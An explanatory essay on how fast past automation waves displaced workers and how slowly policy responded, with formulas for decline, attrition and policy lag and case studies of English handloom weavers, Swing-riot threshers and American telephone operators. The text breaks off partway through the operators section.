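# How fast past automation waves displaced workers and how fast policy responded

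## How to measure the speed of job loss and of policy

Labour displacement is the loss of existing jobs to machines, software or imports. It happened to English handloom weavers in the early nineteenth century, to American telephone operators and farm workers in the twentieth, and to factory workers in many rich countries after Chinese manufactured goods began to arrive in volume in the 1990s. Economists now ask whether artificial intelligence is displacing office workers. Governments today respond to job loss mainly with social insurance, public schemes that pay people who lose income through unemployment, disability, sickness or old age. In most of the historical cases, support came years after the job losses began, and in some it never came.

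To judge whether support reached people who lost their jobs while they could still use it, we need to measure how fast the jobs disappeared and how long the government took to respond. Money in the first months after a layoff covers the rent and gives people time to look for decent work. Ten years later, the same money goes to people who have long since taken a worse job or retired. In Chicago Booth's *Industrial Revolution to AI*, an account of a 2026 public event, speed is the subject of one of four questions that the economist Erik Hurst asks of any disruptive technology. The others are whether it replaces workers or helps them, whether their skills transfer, and what stands between them and the growing sectors. When the audience asked whether policy could keep pace with AI, the answer was "probably not".

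### Displacement, gross and net

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people as displaced if they lost or left a job because their plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work for them, or their position or shift was abolished. This definition is broader than labour displacement in the sense used here, because it includes a shop that closes in a recession as well as a typing pool that closes because of word processors. The Bureau counted 7.4 million displaced workers in 2023–25, 3.3 million of whom had held their jobs for at least three years, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *Manufacturing Worker Displacement Jumps, Raising Demand Questions for Distributors*.

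Gross job loss is the number of jobs that end. The net change in employment is what remains after adding the jobs that begin, and the two can differ enormously. In 2025, by the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026), American employers hired 63.0 million people, while 62.8 million left or lost a job. The net change was a gain of about 0.2 million. Anyone who looked only at that figure would miss 21.2 million layoffs and discharges. (Most of these were not displacement. They include seasonal layoffs and people whom employers fired for poor work.)

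A growing economy can still have many displaced workers. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, found that US firms operating before 1978 had 5.69 million fewer jobs in 1998, while total payroll employment grew by 37.43 million. Newer firms made up the difference, but they did not necessarily hire the same people or open in the same towns. Early in an automation wave, however, net figures can look worse than they will turn out to be, because payroll statistics record cuts at existing firms promptly and new kinds of work late.

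### The yearly rate of decline, and attrition

To compare an occupation that shrank over fifteen years with one that shrank over fifty, it helps to convert each into a constant yearly percentage. If E₀ is employment at the start and Eₜ is employment t years later, the yearly rate of decline is

d = 1 − (Eₜ/E₀)^(1/t)

In *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that American office and administrative support occupations will shrink by 4.0%, or 752,100 jobs, between 2025 and 2035. That makes d only 0.4% a year. The Bureau assumes that technological progress will continue at its historical pace, and warns that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster.

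Whether d puts anyone out of work depends on attrition, the shrinking of an occupation as people retire or quit and are not replaced. Let a be the yearly rate at which people leave an occupation voluntarily. Employers can make the whole reduction by leaving some vacancies unfilled if d is below a, but they have to lay off the difference, d − a, each year if d is above a. This follows from the accounting in *Occupational separations* (Wolf and Lockard, 2018), where openings in an occupation equal the number of people who leave it plus the net change in employment. When an occupation shrinks faster than people leave it, that sum is negative, and its size is the number of layoffs.

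According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Separations Methodology Frequently Asked Questions*, employers still recruit in nearly all declining occupations because more workers leave than jobs disappear, and only a very rapid decline ends hiring completely. The Bureau counts workers as having left their occupation if they stay out of the labour force for at least four months or move to a different major group of occupations. By this definition, about 18.9 million Americans leave their occupation each year. The Bureau put total employment in 2018 at 160.9 million, so the average rate is nearly 12%.

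The 12% figure does not suit every case, because it includes people who move to other occupations, which they can do only while those occupations are hiring. In 2025 American quits fell by 1.3 million as layoffs rose by 1.2 million, which suggests that attrition weakens when workers need it most. An ageing workforce does not necessarily raise attrition, since older workers retire more but change occupation less. Also, a is an average, so an occupation that needs no layoffs overall may still have some, because retirements at one firm do not help workers at another firm that shuts.

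### The three stages of policy lag

The policy lag, L, is the time from the start of job loss to the arrival of support. Friedman (1948), in *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability*, split the delay in any government response into the time between the need for action and its recognition, between recognition and action, and between action and effect. Friedman had recessions in mind. Applied to displaced workers, the same division gives:

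- a recognition lag, while officials and legislators notice that jobs are going;
- an enactment lag, while the legislature passes a law;
- a delivery lag, while an agency gets money to people.

Textbooks use close equivalents; OpenStax's *Practical Problems with Discretionary Fiscal Policy* has recognition, legislative and implementation lags.

Attrition probably lengthens the recognition lag, since an occupation that shrinks through retirements produces no plant closures or unemployment lines for legislators to notice. In principle the lag could be negative, because an accurate forecast would let a government act before the need arose. Friedman raised this possibility but dismissed it because forecasters had a poor record.

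An automatic stabiliser is a programme that pays out more when job loss rises, without a new law. Unemployment insurance, for example, makes weekly payments for a limited time to people who have lost a job and meet the work-history rules, so total payments rise as layoffs bring more claims. Macmillan's *Should Policy Be Active or Passive?* treats such programmes as having no "inside lag", the delay between a shock and the policy response to it. Friedman noted that although nobody has to recognise the shock before automatic payments begin, claims still take time to process, though good administration can make that time negligible. For a stabiliser already in law, L is therefore only the delivery lag.

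A programme that needs a new law goes through all three stages, and it can go through enactment more than once. In 2010–11 Congress had to extend unemployment insurance repeatedly, and according to EconoFact some extensions lapsed before they restarted. Dynan and Elmendorf (2025) simulated the last two American recessions with extra automatic stabilisers in place of the stimulus Congress enacted. In their preferred calibration, unemployment fell faster after the Great Recession of 2007–09 because the support lasted longer.

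However, stabilisers have an important weakness in cases of displacement. A benefit that runs out after some months is much less suitable for a worker in a vanishing occupation than for one whose old kind of job will come back. An extension that depends on the overall unemployment rate will also not start when one occupation collapses in an otherwise healthy economy.

Speed is also separate from reach, the share of displaced workers who receive a form of support. Some miss out because they don't meet the work-history rules, because the programme covers only one cause of job loss, or because they can't get through the paperwork. The American relief cheques of 2020 reached some people quickly and others late or never, so the delivery lag for one law varied from person to person.

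### An invented example

Suppose an occupation employs 1 million people, and 4% of them leave it each year of their own accord. Jobs begin to disappear, and support arrives L years later. When d is greater than a, the number of people whom employers lay off before any support exists is

(d − a) × E₀ × (1 − (1 − d)^L) / d

The first part, (d − a) × E₀, is the number of layoffs in year one. Multiplying it by the fraction gives total layoffs over all the years, accounting for the smaller workforce each year. When d is less than or equal to a, the total is zero.

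If the lag is five years and employment falls by 3% a year, about 141,000 jobs disappear, but no one has to be laid off. If employment falls by 10% a year, about 410,000 jobs disappear. Attrition accounts for 164,000 of them, and employers lay off the other 246,000 workers. The table gives the same calculation for other rates and lags, with the attrition rate a at 4% throughout.

| Yearly rate of decline | Laid off before support, 2-year lag | 5-year lag | 10-year lag |
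|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 20,000 | 45,000 | 80,000 |
| 10% | 114,000 | 246,000 | 391,000 |
| 20% | 288,000 | 538,000 | 714,000 |

Layoffs rise much faster than the rate of decline. Doubling the rate from 5% to 10% multiplies five-year layoffs by more than five, because attrition covers the first four percentage points in both cases. Layoffs are also highest early on. At 10%, employers lay off 60,000 people in year one and 39,000 in year five, so a programme that starts at the end of year five comes after the heaviest layoffs.

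The number of people helped falls further if the programme covers only some of those laid off. In year six, employers lay off about 35,000 more workers. If the new programme reaches a third of them and pays nothing for earlier losses, it supports roughly 12,000 people, about 4% of everyone laid off since the decline began.

### What the formula leaves out

It leaves out people who were never hired. A stable occupation of 1 million with 4% annual attrition hires 40,000 newcomers a year, or 200,000 over five years. If it shrinks by 3% a year, it hires only about 47,000 over the same period. The "harmless" row of the table therefore leaves out about 153,000 lost openings. The loss falls on entrants, the people choosing their first job after the decline has started, while people already in the occupation may hardly notice. No programme for displaced workers would count these entrants, since they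 had no job to lose.

Measures of job loss also leave out wages. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) finds that relative pay has fallen steadily since 1985 in American occupations more exposed to automation. Pay in occupations where machines could do every task fell by up to 50% relative to pay in occupations where they could do none.

*The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* estimates that, because adoption was gradual, workers changing occupations absorbed about two-thirds of the lost demand, and the rest lowered pay.

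Incumbent workers can lose a little income even when their occupation shrinks slowly enough to need few layoffs. Edin, Evans, Michaels and colleagues studied Swedish occupations that shrank over years or decades, and attribute the modest size of the losses to retirements, fewer entrants and moves into other work. In the full study, they estimate the losses at about 2–5% of average cumulative earnings between 1986 and 2013, and considerably more for workers who started near the bottom of their occupation's pay scale. In *Declining Occupations and Career Outcomes in Norway*, Barth, Hoen and colleagues found 4.7% lower cumulative earnings for workers in occupations that lost at least a quarter of their jobs between 2007 and 2024, or at least 1.7% a year. Both results fit the idea that slow decline reduces incumbents' earnings less than mass layoffs do, though neither covers a decline as fast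 as 10% a year across a whole occupation.

The formula also leaves out what happens after the layoff, so someone who finds an equally good job in a week counts the same as someone who never works again. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026), 3.3 million long-tenured Americans were displaced in 2023–25. In January 2026, 66.1% of them had work, 18.3% were unemployed and 15.7% had left the labour force, so support would still have been useful to about a third of them.

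### Why the measures are hard to apply

A furniture factory that closed in 2009 may have lost orders to the recession, customers to Chinese imports and some of its jobs to new machinery, and d does not separate these causes. The start date is also a judgement, and counting from the first year of decline rather than from the first mass layoffs can change L by years. The American survey of displaced workers began only in 1984, so for earlier cases historians mostly have employment totals, often from censuses ten years apart. Even modern occupational data are rough. Wolf and Lockard cite a comparison in which survey records and employers' records disagreed about a worker's detailed occupation 42.4% of the time. Esposito and Zhang point out that new kinds of work can be recorded under old or residual job titles until the classification is updated.

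When censuses are far apart, the average rate of job loss between them hides the years of fastest decline. Suppose a census shows that an occupation of 1 million lost 40% of its jobs in a decade. If the decline was steady, employment fell 5% a year and, with 4% annual attrition, employers laid off about 79,000 workers. If the whole decline came in three of the ten years, the rate in those years was nearly 16% and employers laid off about 298,000. The census totals would be the same in both cases. *Automation and occupational mobility* (2019) reports a similar pattern in simulations, where unemployment in heavily automated occupations rose more during the steepest part of the transition than over the transition as a whole. A yearly rate calculated from two distant censuses is best read as a minimum for the worst year between them.

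## English handloom weavers and threshers, 1800–1850

In the first half of the nineteenth century, machines took over two of the most common kinds of manual work in England. Power looms replaced people who wove cotton cloth at home, and threshing machines replaced farm labourers who beat grain out of its husks in winter. Historians have enough estimates of the number of weavers to calculate how fast their jobs disappeared. Nobody counted the threshers, but their response to the machines is much better documented.

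### Cheap yarn made weavers prosperous

Machines took over spinning cotton into yarn before they took over weaving the yarn into cloth. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and 300 by about 1795, according to Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*. Yarn became cheap and plentiful, but people still wove it on handlooms, usually at home. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to start, so thousands of people took it up, including spinners who had lost their work. The number of handloom cotton weavers in Britain rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 212,000 in 1813.

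Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, estimates that the number of handloom weavers peaked at close to 250,000 around 1810–20. By the early nineteenth century, on Allen's estimate, one British man in ten wove cotton and earned two or three times as much as a labourer. Allen checked contemporary reports of pay against incomes calculated from the price of cloth. Manufacturers supplied the yarn and paid weavers by the piece, so a weaver's income was the price of the cloth minus the cost of the yarn and the manufacturer's own costs and income. Both methods show weavers earning more than labourers for roughly twenty years from the 1790s.

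### How a slow machine displaced them

Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in the 1780s and spent about £30,000 on the idea without making it profitable. William Horrocks of Stockport built the first commercially successful one and patented it in 1803. It averaged 35 picks a minute, a pick being one pass of the shuttle across the loom. A good handloom weaver made 100, or about 65 after allowing for time spent setting up and mending broken threads.

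Factory owners made up for this by running the looms for 12 to 14 hours a day and by hiring women, who earned less than handloom weavers. Another invention of 1803, the dressing machine, stiffened the yarn with flour before it went on the loom, so that one weaver with an assistant could run two looms instead of one. The looms then got faster, as Allen's figures show:

| Date | Effective picks per minute |
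|---|---|
| Good handloom weaver | 65 |
| Power loom, 1803 | 35 |
| By about 1820 | 65 |
| 1822 | 76 |
| 1836 | 100 |
| 1842 | 130 |
| 1860 | 200 |

Allen argues that the weavers' high pay brought the power loom into use. Using average prices from 1800–14, Allen modelled a mill with 100 power looms and dressing machines. It earned a 10% return at 36 picks a minute, almost exactly the speed Horrocks had reached. If weavers had never earned more than building labourers, Allen estimated, a piece of cloth would have sold for 249 pence instead of 279, and the mill would have needed looms running at about 64 picks a minute to break even. Inventors would have had to improve the loom for nearly twenty more years before it was profitable, and they might have given up.

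Ulster provides some support for this. Linen weavers there earned so little that hand weaving survived into the 1840s, although the same power looms needed only small changes to weave linen. Mills adopted them in the 1850s, after the Famine had cut the population and raised wages. The close match between the model and Horrocks' loom is weaker evidence, because Allen had to project some of the mill's costs back from 1818.

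Power looms spread slowly at first. Britain had about 2,400 in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820. Growth was quickest around Manchester, where there were about 2,000 in 1818 and 5,732 in 1821, according to an 1823 text in the Modern History Sourcebook. By 1833 the country had at least 100,000.

### Wages fell long before jobs did

In 1910, the statistician George Henry Wood compiled estimates of cotton employment, which Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce. The last column of the table shows yearly rates calculated from these estimates with the formula from the previous section.

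| Year | Handloom weavers | Cotton factory workers | Yearly change in weavers since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | 60,000 | |
| 1801 | 164,000 | 83,000 | +3.3% |
| 1813 | 212,000 | 107,000 | +2.2% |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 126,000 | +1.8% |
| 1831 | 240,000 | 187,000 | 0% |
| 1839 | 135,000 | 259,000 | −6.9% |
| 1850 | 40,000 | 331,000 | −10.5% |
| 1862 | 3,000 | 452,000 | −19.4% |

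Between 1831 and 1850 the number of weavers fell by 9.0% a year. The rate doubled after 1850, but by then only 40,000 weavers were left. The early figures are rough. Wood gives exactly 240,000 weavers for every year listed between 1820 and 1831, which looks like a repeated guess, and another contemporary estimate gives 250,000 as late as 1834.

Handloom weavers' pay was already falling while their numbers were still growing. Between 1806 and 1820 the number of weavers rose by 30%, while their weekly pay in Wood's series fell by 59%, from 20 shillings to just over 8. Factory workers earned about 10 shillings throughout those years, so weavers went from earning twice a factory wage to earning about a fifth less. The buying power of weavers' pay more than halved on any of the standard price indices. A parliamentary committee of 1835 estimated that a week's earnings bought an average of 281 pounds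 of food in 1797–1804 and 103 pounds in 1818–25. By 1830 weekly pay in Wood's series had fallen further, to just over 6 shillings.

Manufacturers paid by the piece, so weavers responded to lower rates by working longer. They had worked perhaps four days a week in the good years. By the 1830s many were working 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week, so hourly pay fell more than weekly pay. Some of the evidence given to the committee came from weavers who were asking for help and had reason to exaggerate, but historians have found similar accounts from people with no sympathy for them.

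Easy entry into the trade probably did more than the power loom to lower handloom weavers' pay at first, since people kept becoming weavers even as pay fell. Acemoglu and Johnson connect the collapse in pay with the adoption of power looms in the 1810s, but by their own figures factories employed only 3,000 weavers in 1813 and 11,000 in 1820, too few to explain the early fall. After 1820 the power loom became the main cause and removed any chance that pay would recover.

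Some historians stress that weavers stayed in the trade because they disliked factory discipline. At home they chose when to work and had their families close by, and some weavers thought that entering a mill meant becoming a servant. But many had no other work to go to. Mill owners preferred women and children at the power looms, and factory work expanded quickly only from the 1820s. Coal hewers in Northumberland earned slightly less in 1822 than in 1800–02, and real wages across the economy hardly rose until at least the 1820s, so other trades were not short of workers.

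The cotton industry gained jobs overall between 1831 and 1862, losing 237,000 handloom weavers and adding 265,000 factory workers. But in the worst years, from 1831 to 1850, it lost 200,000 weavers and added 144,000 factory workers, so employment fell by 56,000.

Nobody measured how many weavers would have retired, died or left anyway. If attrition had been 4% a year, as in the earlier invented example, about 110,000 of the 200,000 weavers lost from the trade between 1831 and 1850 would have left because the work had gone. The historian E. P. Thompson thought the occupation died out through a lack of recruits and early deaths caused by poverty. Later historians have disputed both the timing and the cause, according to the Open University's *'Alas Poor Weavers'*, and few have looked in the archives for data on deaths.

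English bootmaking mechanised later and more gently than handloom weaving. *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) includes an economist's abstract of a study of more than 170 million census records from 1851 to 1911. Bootmaking lost 152,000 craft jobs and gained 144,000 new ones. Machines rarely displaced existing bootmakers, because most of the decline in craft jobs came from young men choosing other work. Handloom weaving was still attracting workers fourteen years after its pay began to fall, so a great many people were still in the trade when the jobs disappeared.

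### Relief funds, riots and inquiries

England already had a relief system, the Poor Law, when weavers' pay collapsed. Each parish taxed local property through the poor rates, and its officials decided whom to help and how much to give. They often gave money or food to people living at home, and in many places they topped up low wages. Weavers could apply without waiting for a new law, so the enactment lag for this basic relief was zero. Many relied on the parish to supplement their earnings even in the better years of the late 1810s and early 1820s. Bythell (2011), in *The problem of poverty*, credits public and private charity with keeping weavers alive through the worst slumps, though it did nothing to stop the trade's decline.

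The Poor Law's weakness was that each parish paid for its own poor. Weavers lived close together and were most of the population in many Lancashire villages, so a slump both raised claims and cut the taxes that paid for them. Modern automatic stabilisers avoid this by drawing on money from the whole country. Scottish weavers depended more on voluntary funds. Wealthy Scots gave heavily in the slumps of 1819 and 1826, and *The Industrial Revolution*, an older history, explains that they would have given less in England, where the Poor Law provided so much relief.

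In 1807 more than 130,000 people signed a petition for a legal minimum wage for weavers, according to Spartacus Educational's *Handloom Weavers*, but Parliament refused. In 1809 Parliament awarded Cartwright £10,000 because other inventors had infringed the power loom patents. Weavers went on strike in 1808 and again in 1818. Their anger also added support to the campaign to widen the vote. In August 1819 troops broke up a reform meeting of perhaps 60,000 people in Manchester, which became known as the Peterloo Massacre.

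Economists were slow to see the problem too. David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day, told the Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. He retracted this view in 1821, in a chapter added to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress helped change his mind, since he had heard the theoretical argument against his view in 1817 and rejected it.

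A financial crisis that began in late 1825 depressed the cotton trade until 1827. Food prices rose sharply at the same time. East Lancashire had about 60,000 handloom weavers in a population of 150,000, and the Open University estimates that between half and three-quarters of the weavers had too little work or none. On 24 April 1826 crowds began attacking mills, and over the next few days they destroyed more than 1,000 power looms but left most other property alone. Soldiers shot and killed six people at Chatterton, and magistrates arrested about twenty ringleaders at night.

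Some manufacturers then agreed to pay a standard rate, which they admitted was too low to live on, but others undercut them. The manufacturers who had kept to the agreement asked William Huskisson, the minister in charge of trade, for a minimum wage law. Huskisson called the idea "vain and hazardous" and refused.

In 1827 Parliament's Select Committee on Emigration reported distress close to famine among weavers in parts of Lancashire, Cheshire, Yorkshire, Cumberland and Scotland. Its report, extracted as *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers*, found that poor rates, the local taxes that funded the Poor Law, were nearly exhausted in many places and that the smaller taxpayers now needed relief themselves. The committee thought that government should protect inventions like the power loom. But it saw "little hope that any revival of trade" would restore the weavers' work, and other trades had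 no room for them.

The committee proposed emigration as the remedy. A private relief fund offered £25,000 if others would add £50,000. The combined sum would have settled just over 1,200 families, or six to seven thousand people, in Britain's North American colonies. Even if every emigrant, including the children, had been a weaver, the scheme would have reached under 3% of the trade.

By 1827, some members of Parliament understood that the weavers' jobs would not return. That was about twenty years after pay began to fall but four years before employment fell in Wood's figures, so the recognition lag is long if measured from wages and negative if measured from jobs. Recognition was also uneven, and in 1834 MPs were still arguing about whether to hold an inquiry. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, one supporter of an inquiry rejected as "utterly fallacious" another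 member's statements that the weavers' condition had greatly improved.

The Commons set up a committee, which reported on the weavers' petitions in 1834 and 1835. John Maxwell chaired it and, with the manufacturer John Fielden, called witnesses sympathetic to the weavers. Hansard's *hand loom weavers* records Maxwell telling the Commons that the question affected a million people. In 1835 he introduced Fielden's minimum wage bill, but it had no chance against MPs who opposed any interference in wages. Maxwell once tried to bring in a bill as an amendment to other business, and the House voted 82 to 39 to carry on with that business, according to Hansard. Lord John Russell, a leading minister, did not object to its being introduced at a proper time.

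Fielden kept pressing, and in December 1837 he presented a petition from Manchester, which by its own estimate had at least 6,000 weavers. According to Hansard, visitors to 876 families there found 3,274 people living off the earnings of 1,740 looms.

That year the government appointed a Royal Commission on Hand-Loom Weavers, chaired by the economist Nassau Senior. Assistant commissioners toured the textile districts, including those that made silk, wool and linen, and their reports appeared in 1839 and 1840. One commissioner, William Hickson, wrote a separate report in favour of national schooling and of abolishing the Corn Laws, the tariffs that kept bread expensive. The commission did not recommend protecting weavers' wages. When it signed its final report in February 1841, about 107,000 of the 240,000 cotton weavers remained, assuming a steady decline between Wood's figures. Parliament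 repealed the Corn Laws in 1846, and a year later 53,000 cotton weavers remained.

The weavers never got support designed for them, so the enactment lag has no end date. Parish relief was immediate but did little more than keep people from starving. Many weavers joined the Chartists, the mass movement of the late 1830s and 1840s to win working men the vote, and some backed the wing willing to use force.

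### Threshing and the winter

Threshing separates grain from its husks. Labourers did it by beating the cut crop on a barn floor with a flail, two sticks joined by a strap. The work was tedious, but it employed them in winter, when farms had little other work. It provided as much as half of a rural labourer's winter income, according to Caprettini and Voth (2020) in *Rage against the Machines*. They cite a landowner who described a parish near Canterbury with 23 barns and no machines, where at least fifteen men could expect threshing work until May.

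Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786. Adoption picked up after 1810, when the machines became cheaper and more reliable. Horse-driven machines raised output per worker about fivefold, and water-powered ones about tenfold. Farmers could run them with horses, women and boys. Unlike the power loom, the threshing machine did not lead to a large new industry that could eventually hire people.

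The yearly rate of decline in threshing work cannot be calculated, because threshing was a seasonal part of a labourer's job and no census counted it. The available evidence is a survey of rural unemployment in 1834. Caprettini and Voth report winter unemployment of 7.6% where threshing machines had spread and 5.5% where they had not, with no difference in summer. These figures are probably the amounts by which winter unemployment exceeded summer unemployment, because the paper's summary table gives an average winter rate of 12.8% across all parishes with data. On either reading, winter unemployment was about two percentage points higher where the machines had spread. The gap may have been larger before the riots, since rioters had broken many machines by 1834.

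### The Swing riots

In August 1830 labourers in Kent began breaking threshing machines. Unrest spread across 45 counties, with more than 3,000 incidents over about two years, including arson, looting and attacks on officials. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830. Farmers and landlords received threatening letters signed by a mythical "Captain Swing".

Caprettini and Voth tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for farm sales and manufacturers' advertisements that mentioned a threshing machine, and added machines listed in official surveys of agriculture. They then matched these to records of riots in 9,674 parishes. The probability of a riot was 26.1% in parishes with a machine and 13.6% in those without. The gap remained after they controlled for population density, the share of people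 in farming and distance from the first riot.

This comparison could understate the machines' effect if farmers who feared trouble avoided buying them, or overstate it if some hidden feature of a parish produced both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as an instrument, meaning something that affects the supposed cause but should affect the outcome only through that cause. Wheat was the only grain that early machines could thresh profitably, and British farmers preferred to grow it on light soil because heavy clay was hard to work. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil.

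Heavy soil also went with fewer riots in 1830–32. Before 1830, soil type made no significant difference to unrest, and heavy-soil parishes were similar to others in population density, occupations and spending on the poor, so soil probably affected the riots through its effect on the use of threshing machines. Wheat districts may still have differed in ways that mattered only in 1830, such as how badly a poor harvest hit them. The study controls for how well the land suited cereals in general, which reduces but does not remove this concern.

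The soil method gives about 6.4 extra riots per recorded machine, against 0.4 from the simple comparison. The larger figure should not be taken literally, because the roughly 600 recorded machines would then account for some 3,800 riots, more than actually happened. It is probably too high because most machines were never advertised. Rioters attacked machines in 320 parishes, only 36 of which had an advertisement for one, so each recorded machine probably stands for several others. The finding that machines increased rioting is well supported, but the size of the effect per machine is uncertain.

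Caprettini and Voth split the parishes into two halves by distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing towns. In the nearer half, the link between threshing machines and riots was only a third as strong. They suggest that labourers near a town could leave for work there, while those further away had more reason to riot. This part of the study uses the simple comparison because the soil method is less precise in smaller samples.

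### Did harvests, enclosure or the Poor Law cause the unrest?

Joel Mokyr and two other economic historians argued in 2015 that historians had greatly exaggerated workers' fear of machines, both in the Swing riots and among the Luddites, textile workers who broke machinery between 1811 and 1816. Caprettini and Voth (2018) quote this argument and set out to answer it in *Rage against the machines*, a policy brief on an earlier version of their study.

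Labourers also had real grievances besides threshing machines. The spring and summer of 1830 were unusually wet and the harvest was poor. News of revolutions in France and Belgium reached the villages that year. Enclosure, the conversion of common land into private farms, had taken away places where labourers kept a cow or a few sheep. Workers from Ireland pushed wages down, and many people hated how parish officials ran the Poor Law. Most recorded incidents did not involve breaking a threshing machine, and in some places rioters drove out the overseers of the poor.

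But a bad harvest or a revolution abroad affected the whole country, so neither can explain why riots were twice as common in parishes with machines, unless those parishes were also hit harder by these events. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020), Voth compared the riots to a wildfire, which needs both a dry forest and someone to throw a match. On this view, hardship had already made the countryside prone to riots, and threshing machines made some parishes more so.

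The enclosure evidence fits that account. The link between machines and riots was markedly stronger in districts with more enclosed land, where labourers had less to fall back on when they lost their winter work. Since machines made a difference within enclosed districts, enclosure alone is unlikely to explain the unrest. However, the enclosure records cover only about 6,700 of the parishes and give a single figure for each district.

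The evidence on the Poor Law is much thinner. In the 2018 brief, Caprettini and Voth reported that machines were less closely linked to riots in parishes that gave more generous relief. But in the 2020 article, they wrote that they lacked the data to control for discontent with the Poor Law or for Irish immigration. Their figures for relief spending cover 1,251 parishes, about one in eight. Together, the studies make a good case that threshing machines were a substantial cause of the riots, but they cannot be used to compare the machines with every other cause.

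### Repression, the Reform Act and the new Poor Law

The government sent in the army and set up a special court, which passed 252 death sentences. Most of those condemned were not executed, and many were imprisoned or transported to Australia instead. The riots slowed the spread of the machines. According to the 2018 brief, farmers in places with unrest avoided installing new machinery afterwards, and fewer people living near the riots took out patents.

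The riots may also have changed who could vote. Before 1832, fewer than 10% of British men had the vote. The main wave of riots fell between the general elections of 1830 and 1831. In *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck used this timing to compare the number of riots within ten kilometres of each English constituency with its 1831 result. Constituencies with more riots nearby elected more politicians who favoured reform, and the new House of Commons passed the Reform Act of 1832. The study shows that voters near the violence shifted towards reform. It is harder to know whether the Act would have failed without the riots, since reform already had many supporters in 1830. The finding matters for the theory that elites concede reform under threat.

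The Reform Act gave the vote to more men with property, but farm labourers and most weavers still could not vote. A royal commission began investigating the Poor Law in 1832. Its report blamed the old system for encouraging idleness and low wages. Nassau Senior, who later chaired the weavers' commission, was one of the report's main authors. In 1834 the Parliament chosen by the wider electorate passed the Poor Law Amendment Act, which made poor relief harder to get.

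The Act grouped parishes into unions under a central authority in London, which was to apply the same rules everywhere. An able-bodied person who wanted help was now supposed to enter a workhouse, where officials deliberately kept conditions worse than those of the poorest independent labourer, reasoning that anyone willing to go in must be destitute. This worked badly for people like the weavers, who usually had some work but could not live on it. Parishes had been able to top up their earnings at home, but now a weaver might have to give up the loom to get any help.

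In a later debate, recorded in Hansard's *repeal of the new poor law*, Fielden pointed out that officials in Nottingham had given people outdoor piecework, with no minimum rate of pay, instead of sending them to the workhouse as the rules required. He took this as proof that the workhouse test had failed even by its inventors' standards. He wanted to return control to local ratepayers, and claimed in the same speech that few petitions had asked for the new law and many had opposed it.

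Threshers therefore never received policy help for their displacement either. Instead, within four years of the riots, Parliament had reduced the only support available to them. Britain had no national unemployment insurance until the National Insurance Act of 1911, nearly fifty years after the number of handloom weavers, by Wood's count, fell to 3,000.

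## American telephone operators and farm workers, 1920–1978

The United States created unemployment insurance in 1935, 24 years after Britain. By then dial telephones had been replacing operators for 16 years, and tractors had been replacing farm workers for at least as long. Operators lost their jobs suddenly, one city at a time, while farm jobs disappeared over half a century. Most farm workers had no unemployment insurance until near the end of that period.

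### How a city lost its operators in one night

In 1920, switchboard operators connected almost every American telephone call by plugging wires into jacks. Most worked for AT&T, which ran the largest part of the network and soon became the country's biggest employer. Nearly all operators were young, white, American-born women, and AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940. Turnover was as high as 40% a year, so many more women passed through the job than held it at any one time. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) estimates that about 14% of white American-born women born around 1900 worked as operators at some point.

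Mechanical switching let callers connect themselves. Each turn of a dial sent electrical pulses that moved switches at the telephone exchange until the circuit was complete. The technology dated from the 1890s, but AT&T did not start adopting it until 1919, when manual switching in large cities had become too complicated and expensive. Dial service covered 32% of the company's telephones by 1930 and 60% by 1940, and AT&T converted the last ones in 1978.

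Preparing an exchange took two to three years. The change itself, which the industry called a cutover, took a few minutes, while technicians cut the wires to the switchboards and connected them to the new equipment. After that, the city needed operators mainly for long-distance, information and emergency calls.

Feigenbaum and Gross used these dates to measure the effects of automation. They collected the dates from AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 pages of local newspapers, then matched them to census records from 1910 to 1940. Most of the study covers 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, because cities of that size usually switched all at once. Of these, 261 had a cutover before the 1940 census. For each of the 261, Feigenbaum and Gross compared the change in women's work after the cutover with the change over the same years in cities of similar size that had not switched.

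This comparison works only if the two groups of cities would otherwise have developed in the same way. City size was by far the best predictor of a cutover, and women's employment had followed similar trends in both groups before the cutovers. Some of the timing also looks accidental. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, switched in March 1939.

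After a cutover, the number of young women working as operators in a city immediately fell by 50% to 80% and did not recover. This drop is largely hidden in national totals. The census counted 182,000 operators in the telephone industry in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940, a decline of only 1.7% a year. But the number who were white, American-born and aged 16 to 25 fell from about 108,000 to 42,000, or 8.9% a year, while the number of other operators, most of them older women, rose by nearly half.

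Operator turnover was near 40% a year, so attrition should easily have covered a national decline of 1.7%, but it could not cover a city's loss of most of its operators in one night. Two years without hiring before the cutover would have shrunk the staff by 64%, but the switchboards presumably needed a full staff until then.

### Incumbents were worse off ten years later

To find out what happened to women who were already operators, Feigenbaum and Gross traced them from one census to the next. Because most women changed their surname when they married, the researchers used family trees on the genealogy site FamilySearch, where descendants had already linked the records. They traced 16,253 operators from 1920 to 1930 and 11,220 from 1930 to 1940, roughly one in six of those they looked for. They weighted the sample to make it more representative and compared each operator with working women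 of similar age and family circumstances in the same neighbourhood.

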